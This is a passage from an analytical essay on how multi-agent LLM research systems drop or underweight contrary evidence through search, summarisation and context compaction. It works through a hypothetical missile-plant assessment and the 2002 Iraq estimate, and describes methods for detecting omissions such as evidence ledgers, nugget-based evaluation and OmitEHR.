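| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages returned for a query together, while the other two summarise one page at a time, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. MS-Agent's searcher had the lowest error rate of all, although it ran the smallest model in that system. Condensing a single document seems to be easy even for a small model, and errors multiply when an agent merges several. (TrajectoryKit ran one small model in every role, which may be why its orchestrator did so badly.)

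Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors began at the orchestrator, even though its error rate was less than half the researcher's. Many of the researcher's bad sentences presumably never reached the report. The method also inflates the orchestrator's share somewhat, because the tracing starts there and stops at the first fault, so a sentence that both agents mishandled counts only against the orchestrator. About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported claims. The rest were citation errors, which matter here because they prevent readers from tracing a vague phrase back to the clerk's report.

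One remedy they tried was to give AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. Over 50 tasks, the share of claims supported by their cited sources rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and overall report quality hardly changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be chance, but the reasoning behind the change is sound. In the fuel example, the agent that writes the key judgments would receive the sentence about 3 March.

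The method starts from sentences an agent wrote, so it cannot count omissions. The sentence "Logistics reporting is mixed" would pass if it kept its citations.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, studied the problem more directly, using complete logs of what agents retrieved and wrote. They had GPT-5 label the errors in 100 research tasks for each of two systems. One label, "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", covers failing to reconcile conflicting sources or relying too heavily on one of them. GPT-5 gave this label to 10 tasks for Open Deep Research and 23 for Step Deep Research. In one task, about the economic effects of small airports, a search result put direct spending linked to Rapid City's airport at $295 million. The report gave $153 million and did not mention the other figure.

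These rates are hard to interpret because the label combines two faults, the systems ran different models, and the study doesn't record how many tasks contained a conflict. If only 30 did, neglecting the conflict in 23 would be a failure rate of about 77%.

### Breadth, depth and retention

Measuring omission requires a list of what a report could have included. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built such lists from Wikipedia. It started from a topic's page, followed links up to three steps away, and turned each link into a fact that a report might cover, such as that the 1980 game Rogue inspired the later game Hack. This gave 44,102 facts for 144 research questions. The agents being tested saw only the questions.

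Breadth measures how much of the ten main branches of a topic a report covers. Depth measures how far the report follows chains of linked facts within a branch, with most weight on the branches it develops best. The overall score for a question is their geometric mean:

$$S=\sqrt{B\times D}$$

On a question about the British television producer Lew Grade, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 27.3 for breadth and 55.2 for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54.5 for breadth and 29.8 for depth. Their overall scores were close, at 38.8 and 40.3. An assessment of the missile plant with Perplexity's balance of breadth and depth might describe the building work in great detail and barely cover logistics. That would be worse for contrary evidence than covering every heading thinly, and a single coverage score would not show this.

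The best of the 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, averaged 53.1 for breadth, 61.9 for depth and 57.0 overall. A low score could mean that an agent never found a fact, or that it found it and left it out. Huang and colleagues separated these causes for seven models on 24 of the questions by checking the retrieved material against the same lists they used to score the reports. Of the facts that the retrieved material fully covered, 47 percent were not fully covered in the report.

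The table shows the percentage of such facts that survived for four of the models, by distance from the main topic.

| Model | All facts | One link away | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 32.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4 | 66.3 | 28.8 | 16.0 |

All seven models lost more facts as the distance from the subject grew. The study did not sort facts by which side of a question they support, so it doesn't show selective neglect. But contrary evidence is often indirect. For example, a depot's delivery log is further from the subject of missiles than a statement by the plant's director. If the pattern carries over to intelligence files, evidence like the log is likely to be left out of the report even after a search has found it.

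Many of these losses occur because the report is short. When Huang and colleagues asked for about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by nearly half and its overall score fell from 49.1 to 43.3. Gemma 4 31B had been writing only 640 words, and its score rose from 32.1 to 34.0 as its reports grew. Length doesn't explain all of the loss, though, because DeepSeek V4 Pro scored five points lower than Qwen3.8 Max with reports of about the same length.

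### Compaction

A single agent on a long task also passes text to its own later steps through compaction, which replaces its history with a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents now routinely compact their history well before the context window is full, because accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction cuts the token count by 90 to 99 percent, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same information.

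Some loss is unavoidable. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remember a series of coin tosses. Each toss adds one bit of information, so a summary of fixed size eventually can't hold every result. Repeated compaction increases the loss. If a detail had an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, it would have a 33 percent chance of surviving five.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of compressing an agent's history on 200 tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many steps as the original run had left. The agent solved 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude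 Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The test is harsh because the agent had no spare steps to look things up again. Some tasks might also have failed on a fourth attempt without any compression.

Later compaction hurt performance on web searches but improved it on programming tasks. Success on web searches fell from 52.9 percent after early compaction to 42.6 percent at the halfway point and 34.6 percent after late compaction, while success on programming tasks rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent. A programming agent's progress is mostly in the files it has changed, which compaction doesn't alter, whereas a searching agent's findings exist only in its history. Intelligence analysis resembles web search, so a late compaction could erase most of what an agent has learned about the plant.

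Summaries can also change the meaning of the information they keep. Chen and colleagues found that some presented a tentative idea as established. This fault appeared in 56.7 percent of the failed runs that ended early and in 46 percent of those that ran out of steps. On the plant question, "a source expects the plant to reopen" might become "the plant is reopening", and an agent that reads the second version has little reason to keep looking for contrary reports.

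Developers' compaction instructions encourage this. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. In 21 of them, developers asked for decisions or next steps as well as facts. Min and Chen also analysed 26,881 entries written by one common summarising tool. Only 3.4 percent of the entries listing exact identifiers, such as names and values, lacked a source in the agent's earlier results, compared with up to 67.7 percent of the entries listing unfinished tasks. After compaction, the agent cannot tell a recorded fact from the summariser's guess. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in the summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in anything the agent had retrieved.

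Min and Chen therefore had a second model delete every entry without a source. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose in each of four tests, by between 2.1 and 8.9 percent. Deletion would remove an invented instruction such as "confirm the reopening date", but it can't restore a fuel report that the summary left out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the compacted text alone does not reveal its errors, so the agent can't notice the omission by rereading its summary.

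### Notes that an agent can search

The alternative is to keep the full history outside the context window. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction in its coding tool Codex can drop details, such as why an attempted repair failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental setting that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

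When an agent can search its history, details left out of its notes are no longer permanently lost, but it still has to retrieve them. An agent with "logistics reporting is mixed" in its notes could search for fuel and find the date, the drivers and the delivery log. But it has to decide to search, and "mixed" gives it little reason to. The note would be much more useful if it pointed to the document, for example "depot clerk reports fuel stopped, document 31, counts against reopening". OpenAI's examples all come from programming, where a failed test often prompts the model to look for what is missing from its notes. An assessment of a foreign missile plant may get no such correction for months.

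### Minority views in summaries

The best measurements of what happens to dissent come from public consultations. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on US tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether their view differed from most people's. Language models summarised the opinions, and another model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

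Every model represented self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Opinions with unusual content, judged by their vectors, also scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the pattern. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference. The size of the gap is less certain, because the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, and the models date from 2025.

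The study's suggested explanation is that people who feel in the minority write with less confidence, often using phrases like "I'm not sure", and that summarisers overlook such statements more easily. It did not test this by rewording the opinions. If the explanation is right, summarisers may also overlook contrary intelligence reports, because careful sources hedge and a contrary report may be more heavily hedged than an official announcement. None of these studies counted how often summaries omit a qualification such as "unconfirmed", which would be worth measuring separately.

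Some methods help summaries cover differing views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models estimated how common each opinion was before writing the summary. This helped larger models cover minority opinions better, but it was less reliable with smaller ones. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) got its best coverage of political perspectives by generating several summaries and choosing the highest-scoring one.

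Allocating space in a summary by how often a point appears works better for opinions than for evidence. If 5 percent of participants oppose a tariff, it may be fair to give their view 5 percent of the summary. A single report of a halted fuel supply in a file of 40 reports is only 2.5 percent of the file, but it might deserve the second sentence of the assessment.

### Selection and omission

Leaving things out is part of an analyst's job, and developers train models to do it too. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in what it writes. Deciding what matters is difficult. A workable test, based on Bayes' rule, is how far the reader's estimate would move if the reader knew about the missing item.

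Suppose the rest of the file supports an 80 percent chance of reopening, or odds of 4 to 1. If fuel deliveries are six times as likely to stop at a plant that is staying shut as at one that is reopening, the clerk's report cuts the odds to 0.67 to 1, or 40 percent. A reader who learns only that logistics reporting is mixed has no reason to change the 80 percent estimate. Leaving out the clerk's report therefore changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably", and the report is significant contrary information that analysts should acknowledge under Directive 203. Leaving out a third newspaper's copy of the governor's announcement would not change the estimate.

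The same test applies to qualifications. If the clerk had heard about the stoppage only from a driver, the ratio might be 1.5 instead of 6, and the estimate would fall only to 73 percent. A summary that reported the stoppage but omitted that it was hearsay would lead the reader to overestimate the chance that the plant would stay shut.

Only an agent that has the original report can apply this test. By the time the orchestrator chooses the key judgments, the clerk's fuel report has been reduced to four words, and the orchestrator cannot infer a ratio of 6 from them. The researcher would have to apply the test while the report is still in its context window, and pass on word for word any item that could change the estimate, with its source and document number. For the clerk's report, that might take 30 words, or about 2 percent of a 1,600-word assessment.

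## How errors without intent produce a slanted assessment

The electricity contract fell just below a search cutoff, and the clerk's fuel report shrank to "logistics reporting is mixed" in a researcher's notes. Neither loss required anyone to want a particular answer about the missile plant. Such losses could still add up to a slant, an estimate that leans further towards one side than the evidence warrants. The argument that they do has three premises:

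1. Documents drop out, or lose weight, according to their wording, repetition, position and fit with what the model expects.
2. In a real file, the features that help a document survive go with the established view, the answer analysts already hold.
3. No later step restores what an earlier step lost.

If all three are true, the assessment will lean towards the established view, though nobody asked for that and every sentence in it may be accurate.

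### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence, at least in experiments, that loss depends on these features. Dense retrievers favour short, literal passages and passages containing the expected answer, models give extra weight to paraphrases, and reports tend to leave out facts that are several steps from the main subject. The evidence is weakest for position, which makes little difference in short lists of search results.

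There is much less evidence that the same features go with the established view. No public study has compared the length, directness and repetition of the reports on each side of a question in an intelligence archive. The main reason to expect a connection is that an established view leads to more documents about it. Once analysts believe that the plant is reopening, they ask collectors for more on the reopening, write assessments with that word in the title, and cite those assessments in later ones. The view is then repeated in a shared vocabulary whether or not it is true. Evidence against it often comes from someone who was writing about another subject, such as the utility company.

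The premise probably holds for many files but fails for some. For example, if the established view were that the plant had shut for good, an agent's report that it would reopen in spring would be the contrary document, and it would match the question almost word for word.

Whether a later step restores a lost document depends on the system's design. A chain of agents that makes a single pass can't restore it. An agent that searches the archive again in different words might recover the electricity contract, as might an officer who remembers reading it, but a reviewer who checks only the draft's citations won't.

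### A formula for the slant

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio for each document. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The log-likelihood ratio of document *i*, written λ<sub>*i*</sub>, is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. It is positive if the document favours reopening, negative if it favours the plant staying shut, and zero if it favours neither. If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the logarithm of the odds before reading anything, the full file gives

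$$L=L_0+\sum_i\lambda_i$$

The corresponding probability is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>), so log-odds of zero mean 50 percent.

Now let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that document *i* survives all four stages. A lost document adds nothing to the sum, so the expected log-odds are

$$E[L]=L_0+\sum_i p_i\lambda_i$$

The formula also covers a document that the model reads but underweights, if *p<sub>i</sub>* is the average share of the document's proper weight that the model gives it in the judgment.

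In an invented example, a file holds 34 reports on whether a plant is reopening, and the odds start even. Thirty reports slightly favour reopening. Each is about 1.2 times as likely if the plant is reopening as if it is staying shut, which adds 0.2 to the natural log-odds of reopening. The other four are each about 4.5 times as likely if the plant is staying shut, which subtracts 1.5. The two sides total +6 and −6, so someone who used the whole file would put the chance of reopening at 50 percent.

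Suppose the supporting reports survive with probability 0.9 and the contrary ones with probability 0.6. The expected log-odds are then 0.9 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent. A small difference in survival rates at each stage is enough to produce this. A report that passes each of the four stages with probability 0.974 has a 0.9 chance of passing them all, while one that passes each with probability 0.88 has a 0.6 chance.

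If both kinds of report survive with probability 0.8, the expected log-odds stay at zero. But the chance of losing at least one of the four contrary reports is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 59 percent, and each one shifts the estimate far more than a supporting report does. The table shows the resulting estimates, with the number of surviving supporting reports held at its average.

| Contrary reports that survive | Chance, both rates 0.8 | Estimate of reopening | Chance, rates 0.9 and 0.6 | Estimate of reopening |
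|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 23% | 13% | 35% |
| 3 | 41% | 57% | 35% | 71% |
| 2 | 15% | 86% | 35% | 92% |
| 1 | 3% | 96% | 15% | 98% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 99% | 3% | over 99% |

With equal rates, the errors go both ways. When all four contrary reports survive, the estimate is too low, because some supporting reports have gone. This isn't selective neglect, but about 18 percent of assessments would still put the chance of reopening at 86 percent or more. With unequal rates, only 13 percent of assessments would come out below 50 percent. (The average of the estimates in that case is 78 percent, not 86, because averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging log-odds.)

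### What copied reports do to the sum

Adding the ratios is correct only if the documents are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the plant was reopening, reading one report would not change the probability of seeing another. Copies are not independent. If the 30 supporting reports are 10 reports in three versions each, the supporting side is worth +2 instead of +6. The whole file then gives log-odds of −4, or a 2 percent chance of reopening. A model that counted every version would give 50 percent with the complete file and 86 percent with the unequal losses.

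Copies also tilt the result even when the model correctly counts each report once. A report in three versions is lost only if all three are lost. If every document survives with probability 0.8, that report survives with probability 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.992, while a contrary report in a single version survives with probability 0.8. The search therefore tends to lose more of the contrary reports, even though it treats all documents alike. Suppose 10 supporting reports are worth +0.6 each, each exists in three versions, and single-version contrary reports offset them. The full file again balances at 50 percent, but the expected log-odds after losses are about 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 76 percent.

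Reports can also be lost together. The four contrary reports might all be utility filings, so a query that misses one may miss them all. If the four are either all kept, with probability 0.8, or all lost, the expected log-odds stay at zero. But the chance of losing all four rises from 0.2 percent to 20 percent, and without them the reopening would appear almost certain in the assessment.

### How a question or an earlier assessment tilts the result

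Suppose a policymaker asks, "How soon could the plant be making missiles again?" The wording presupposes that the plant will reopen, though the policymaker hasn't asked for a slanted answer. An officer passes the question to the agent, which searches for timetables, construction and hiring, and writes an outline with headings to match. Before the agent has opened any documents, reports that contradict a reopening are already less likely to reach the assessment. The CIA's OSIRIS platform already summarises open sources and lets analysts query them through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

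Earlier assessments can also slant a new one if they are stored in the same archive as the raw reports. Their titles and key judgments use much the same wording as later questions on the subject, so they are likely to rank near the top of the search results. If the software lists results in ranked order, the earlier conclusions then appear before the evidence.

An old assessment can also make the model count evidence twice. Suppose last month's assessment put the probability at 86 percent, which is a log-odds of 1.8. An agent that starts from this estimate and reads the same file, with the same losses, adds another 1.8. The estimate rises to 97 percent although no new report has arrived. To avoid this, the agent would have to add only the documents that last month's assessment didn't use, which requires a record of the ones it did.

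Edmondson argues that analytic tradecraft must account for selection effects like these in digital tools, and that the tools can gradually make restraint harder to sustain. More concretely, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* proposes extending the standards for describing sources to cover an AI system's data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. A reviewer with the prompt could at least see that the officer had asked "how soon" without asking "whether".

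People may have slanted the archive before a model searches it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. If officers don't write down dissenting assessments, the model will find fewer of them, and its work will reflect a slant that began with deliberate pressure, even if no one instructed it to favor a conclusion.

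### Late news and averaging

A contrary report is often the newest in the file, and arriving late can increase a document's influence. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, misleading documents succeeded roughly twice as often when they arrived late. If one contrary report in the invented file arrives last and gets its full weight while the other three stay at 0.6, the expected log-odds fall from 1.8 to 1.2, and the estimate falls from 86 to 77 percent. The late report would need 1.8 times its proper weight to bring the estimate back to 50 percent.

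If the effect is as large as the one Zhu and colleagues measured, a report's late arrival could cancel the slant in some systems or even reverse it. But late arrival helps only if the search returns the new report, and a system that orders documents by relevance may not put the newest one last.

Random errors average out to some extent, but the slant from unequal survival rates grows as reports are added. In a balanced file, the slant equals the total weight of evidence on one side times the difference in survival rates, here 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Doubling the number of reports on each side doubles the slant to 3.6, which raises the estimate to 97 percent. Running the same system many times and averaging the answers would make the estimate steadier but leave it just as slanted.

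Errors on different questions might cancel in an agency's overall record if some established views are too alarming and others too relaxed, but that doesn't help a policymaker who has to decide about one plant. The record could also hide the problem, because a lean towards the established view makes an assessment more confident, which improves the score when the view is right, as it often is. The system would do worst on questions where the view was wrong, and a test may include few of those.

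### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The remaining objection is that human analysts also neglect contrary documents. They do, and the best-documented case is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991.

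Two official reviews found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments: the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* by the presidentially appointed WMD Commission. The Carnegie Endowment was less sure, and said in *Intelligence Failures* (2004) that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. A CIA review (2004) concentrated on systemic issues that "channeled" analysts' evaluations. If the official reviews are right, the agencies produced a badly slanted assessment without being ordered to.

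The slant began with the questions given to collectors of human intelligence. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, none of their guidance told them to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons. The guidance assumed that it did, and asked about the extent of production and the location of hidden stocks. The "how soon" search query made the same kind of assumption.

Analysts can also mistake an increase in searching for an increase in the activity they are looking for. From March 2002, analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck more often at suspected sites and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions. The United States had expanded its satellite coverage of those sites that same month, and the WMD Commission concluded that at least part of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. An agent that runs ten searches for construction at the missile plant and one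 for unpaid bills could make the same mistake if it weighed the evidence by counting results.

Analysts also gave contrary evidence too little weight. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and described the rocket explanation as a cover story. Iraq's denial alone deserved little weight, because a guilty government would also deny it, but the match with the rockets was independent evidence and deserved a good deal. In another case, a source described a castor oil factory that could help make the nerve agent sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, but they read the report as meaning that the factory could make both.

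Repetition also made the evidence seem stronger than it was. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Commission noted that daily articles for the president on one topic give an impression of confirmation even if they all rely on the same source. One CIA analyst also told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones.

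Uncertainty then disappeared as analysts built one judgment on another, which both reviews call layering. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, took the scale of the movements to mean that its forces already had them, and concluded from this that production had restarted. If each inference had been 80 percent likely given the one before, all three would have been right only 51 percent of the time. The estimate stated without qualification that production had restarted. Officials also dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments while reconciling them with a separate unclassified paper.

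Later steps restored very little of the neglected evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates, but did not use them. The CIA commissioned an analysis of the tubes, but the contractors worked for one day and used only information the CIA gave them. A second language model that reviews a draft using only the first model's documents has much the same limitation. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute the estimate had named. Analysts discounted this newer evidence because they thought the inspectors were inexperienced.

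The Senate committee's inquiry shows how much the material received depends on what was requested. In June 2003 the agencies gave the committee 19 volumes, about 15,000 pages, of assessments and the reporting behind them. In late October, staff asked for intelligence that contradicted the assessments. The agencies replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes of supporting material. The contradictory intelligence arrived in late November.

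Both reviews were written with hindsight, and neither compared Iraq with cases where the same habits led to a correct answer. The Commission also thought Iraq's history made it reasonable to suspect that the country still had banned weapons, so *L*<sub>0</sub> in the formula was already well above zero. Better use of the contrary evidence might have produced a less confident estimate that still favored the wrong conclusion.

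### Experiments with analysts

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. In a 1989 experiment, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would take. The analysts then received three rounds of reports, each with three items supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral items. This balanced evidence should have left their confidence about the same, but their confidence tended to rise, whichever route they had first chosen. They usually recognised when an item contradicted their choice, but they gave such items less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

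In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants read 60 items about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, in four rounds, and divided 100 points among three possible causes after each round. Items in the early rounds favoured two of the causes, and later items counted against both. Participants gave more weight to items that fitted their current belief, but that belief did not change which side they thought an item supported. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern in the tests by Sadhu and colleagues.

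Half the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that former CIA officer Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, rates each item against each hypothesis, and focuses on the evidence against them. Cheikes and colleagues found that ACH reduced the bias only in people without professional experience. With 12 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

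Whitesmith (2020), in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias*, tested the form of ACH then taught to British intelligence staff, using a disguised version of the Iraq case. It had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the judgment. A meta-analysis in a companion chapter, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, found that accountability, reliance on memory, and the volume and type of information probably all influence how order affects judgment. It found no compelling evidence that order affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. An agency therefore can't assume that people or models will give late evidence more weight, and giving a model an ACH table to fill in may not help much either.

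A model's slant may be no worse than that of the analysts it assists, though no study has given both the same intelligence file and compared what they neglected. But human analysts in different agencies don't all neglect the same documents. In 2002 the Department of Energy, whose staff knew most about centrifuges, disagreed with the CIA's view that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. If five agencies each had an independent 40 percent chance of missing a contrary report, all five would miss it about 1 percent of the time. If they all asked the same search system the same question, that figure could rise to 40 percent.

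## Checking whether every relevant document reached the report

When several agencies rely on one search system, their agreement doesn't show that nothing is missing, so someone has to compare the assessment with the file. A checker can find false statements fairly easily by looking up the document that each sentence cites, but this doesn't reveal omitted documents, because no sentence cites them.

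Omissions may also be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians read 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 invented statements. To find an omission, a checker has to read the whole record, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary includes them. Deciding which facts matter is the hard part, and the available methods differ mainly in who or what does it.

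### An evidence ledger

An evidence ledger is a table with one row for every document in the file, showing what the system did with each one. Software can use the system's logs to fill in some columns, such as whether the search returned the document and whether it entered the context window. The model or an analyst fills in the rest: which side the document favours, how strongly, and where the assessment uses it or why it doesn't.

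| Document | Returned by search | Opened | Side | Likelihood ratio | Use in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, governor's announcement | Yes | Yes | Reopening | 3 | First paragraph |
| 13, same announcement in another newspaper | Yes | Yes | Reopening | 1 | Left out, copy of 12 |
| 31, depot clerk on fuel deliveries | Yes | Yes | Staying shut | 6 | Left out, "logistics reporting is mixed" |
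| 47, electricity contract | No | No | Unknown | – | – |

A reviewer can spot the problem with document 31, the fuel report, in seconds. The model itself estimated that the report is strong evidence that the plant is staying shut, and mixed reporting on logistics is no reason to leave it out. The row for document 47 shows only that nobody has read it, but a reviewer could not learn even that from the assessment alone.

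Lawyers already keep similar records. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case, and reviewers code every collected document as responsive or non-responsive. Such records let people combine the losses from several stages. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives the example of a keyword search that finds 70 percent of the relevant documents, a classifier that keeps 80 percent of those, and human reviewers who keep 75 percent of what remains. The whole process finds 42 percent, yet vendors like to quote only the classifier's figure. With a ledger, an agency could calculate the overall figure separately for supporting and contrary documents.

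The ledger's weakness is in the columns the model fills in. A model that gave the clerk's report too little weight may also enter a likelihood ratio of 1.5 where 6 would be right, and the ledger will still look correct. The log columns don't have this problem as long as the surrounding software writes them and the model can't edit them.

### Coverage, one side at a time

A document can appear in the ledger as "used" when the assessment took only one minor detail from it. A finer check breaks the sources into atomic facts, statements too small to split further, such as "fuel deliveries to the plant stopped on 3 March". A person or a model labels each fact with the side it favours and marks whether the assessment includes it. For each side *s*, coverage is then

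$$C_s=\frac{\text{facts on side } s \text{ that the assessment includes}}{\text{all relevant facts on side } s}$$

Suppose the file yields 60 facts that favour reopening and 12 that count against it, and the assessment includes 30 of the supporting facts and 2 of the contrary ones. Overall coverage is 32 out of 72, or 44 percent, which seems reasonable for a short text, but coverage is 50 percent for the supporting facts and 17 percent for the contrary ones. If the model had picked 32 facts at random, it would have included two or fewer contrary facts only about 3 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

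Counting facts gives a rumour the same weight as a halted fuel supply. Adding up the sizes of their log-likelihood ratios would correct for this. If the two contrary facts in the assessment carry two-thirds of the weight of all the contrary evidence, the omissions matter less than the count suggests. Coverage also can't show whether a fact influenced the judgment, which requires tests that alter the inputs.

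### ARGUE and the TREC reports

The largest measurements of coverage come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems under common conditions. Its report-writing tasks use a framework called ARGUE, which Mayfield and colleagues proposed in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). Assessors write down in advance what a good report should contain, as "nuggets" that each pair a question with its acceptable answers. A judge then goes through the report sentence by sentence, making up to eight yes-or-no decisions. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes two main scores based on these decisions, the share of nuggets that the report covers and the share of its sentences that their citations support. ARGUE also has a rule for reports that correctly state that the collection can't answer a question, according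 to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025). That would suit an intelligence assessment, which should say when the file has no reporting on a topic such as the plant's water supply.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen teams whose systems wrote reports from four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. NIST's assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions for each of 34 requests and judged that no system covered more than about 23 percent of the nuggets. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, but coverage is not. Their view of citation accuracy seems generous, since the assessors found at most 64 percent of any system's sentences fully supported.

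Strict rules partly explain the coverage figure. Reports were limited to 2,000 characters, around 300 words, and a nugget counted only if every citation on its sentence supported the whole sentence. An automatic judge scored one system's coverage at 48 percent under that limit and 64 percent when the limit was raised to 10,000 characters.

The automatic judge gives full credit for any one acceptable answer to a nugget question. If documents in the file disagree about whether the plant has power, and the assessors accept both "yes" and "no" as answers, a report that gives only the "yes" still gets full credit. An agency could fix this by writing a separate nugget for each side, which would also let it measure how well reports cover each side.

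The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that no system loses marks for a document that all of them missed. Nobody can read four million articles, so the assessors drew their nuggets from a pool of documents that at least one participating system had cited or ranked near the top. For a file on a missile plant, the pool would also need documents found by people searching in other ways, such as an analyst who knows how utilities file their contracts.

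### Flagging what a summary left out

Writing nuggets for every new question takes too long for an analyst with a two-hour deadline. OmitEHR avoids this by learning from past summaries which facts people tend to include. Lin and colleagues built it for hospital records, using 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had already summarized. They had GPT-5-mini mark whether each of 2.9 million sentences in the underlying notes was reflected in the summary for that stay. They then trained a small network on most of these labels to estimate a sentence's salience, the probability that a clinician would include its content.

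To check a new AI-written summary *B*, the network ranks all the sentences *S* in the patient's notes and keeps the *K* most salient. A language model then gives each of these a coverage label *f*<sub>cov</sub>, which is 0 if the content is absent from the summary, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if it states it directly. The flagged omissions are

$$O(B)=\{\,s\in \mathrm{Top}_K(S)\;:\;f_{\mathrm{cov}}(s,B)=0\,\}$$

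Lin and colleagues set *K* at 100. Checking one summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. The language model's part of the work doesn't grow with the length of the record.

Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When GPT-5-mini rated salience in place of the trained network, the figures were 83 and 17. This is good evidence that past human choices are a better guide to importance than a general model's ratings, at least in medicine. But the clinicians saw no decoy sentences, so their own false-alarm rate is unknown.

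The study also did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR failed to flag. It must have missed many, because an average record in the test set had about 220 sentences labelled salient and only 100 could go forward. A larger *K* would catch more omissions but require more processing.

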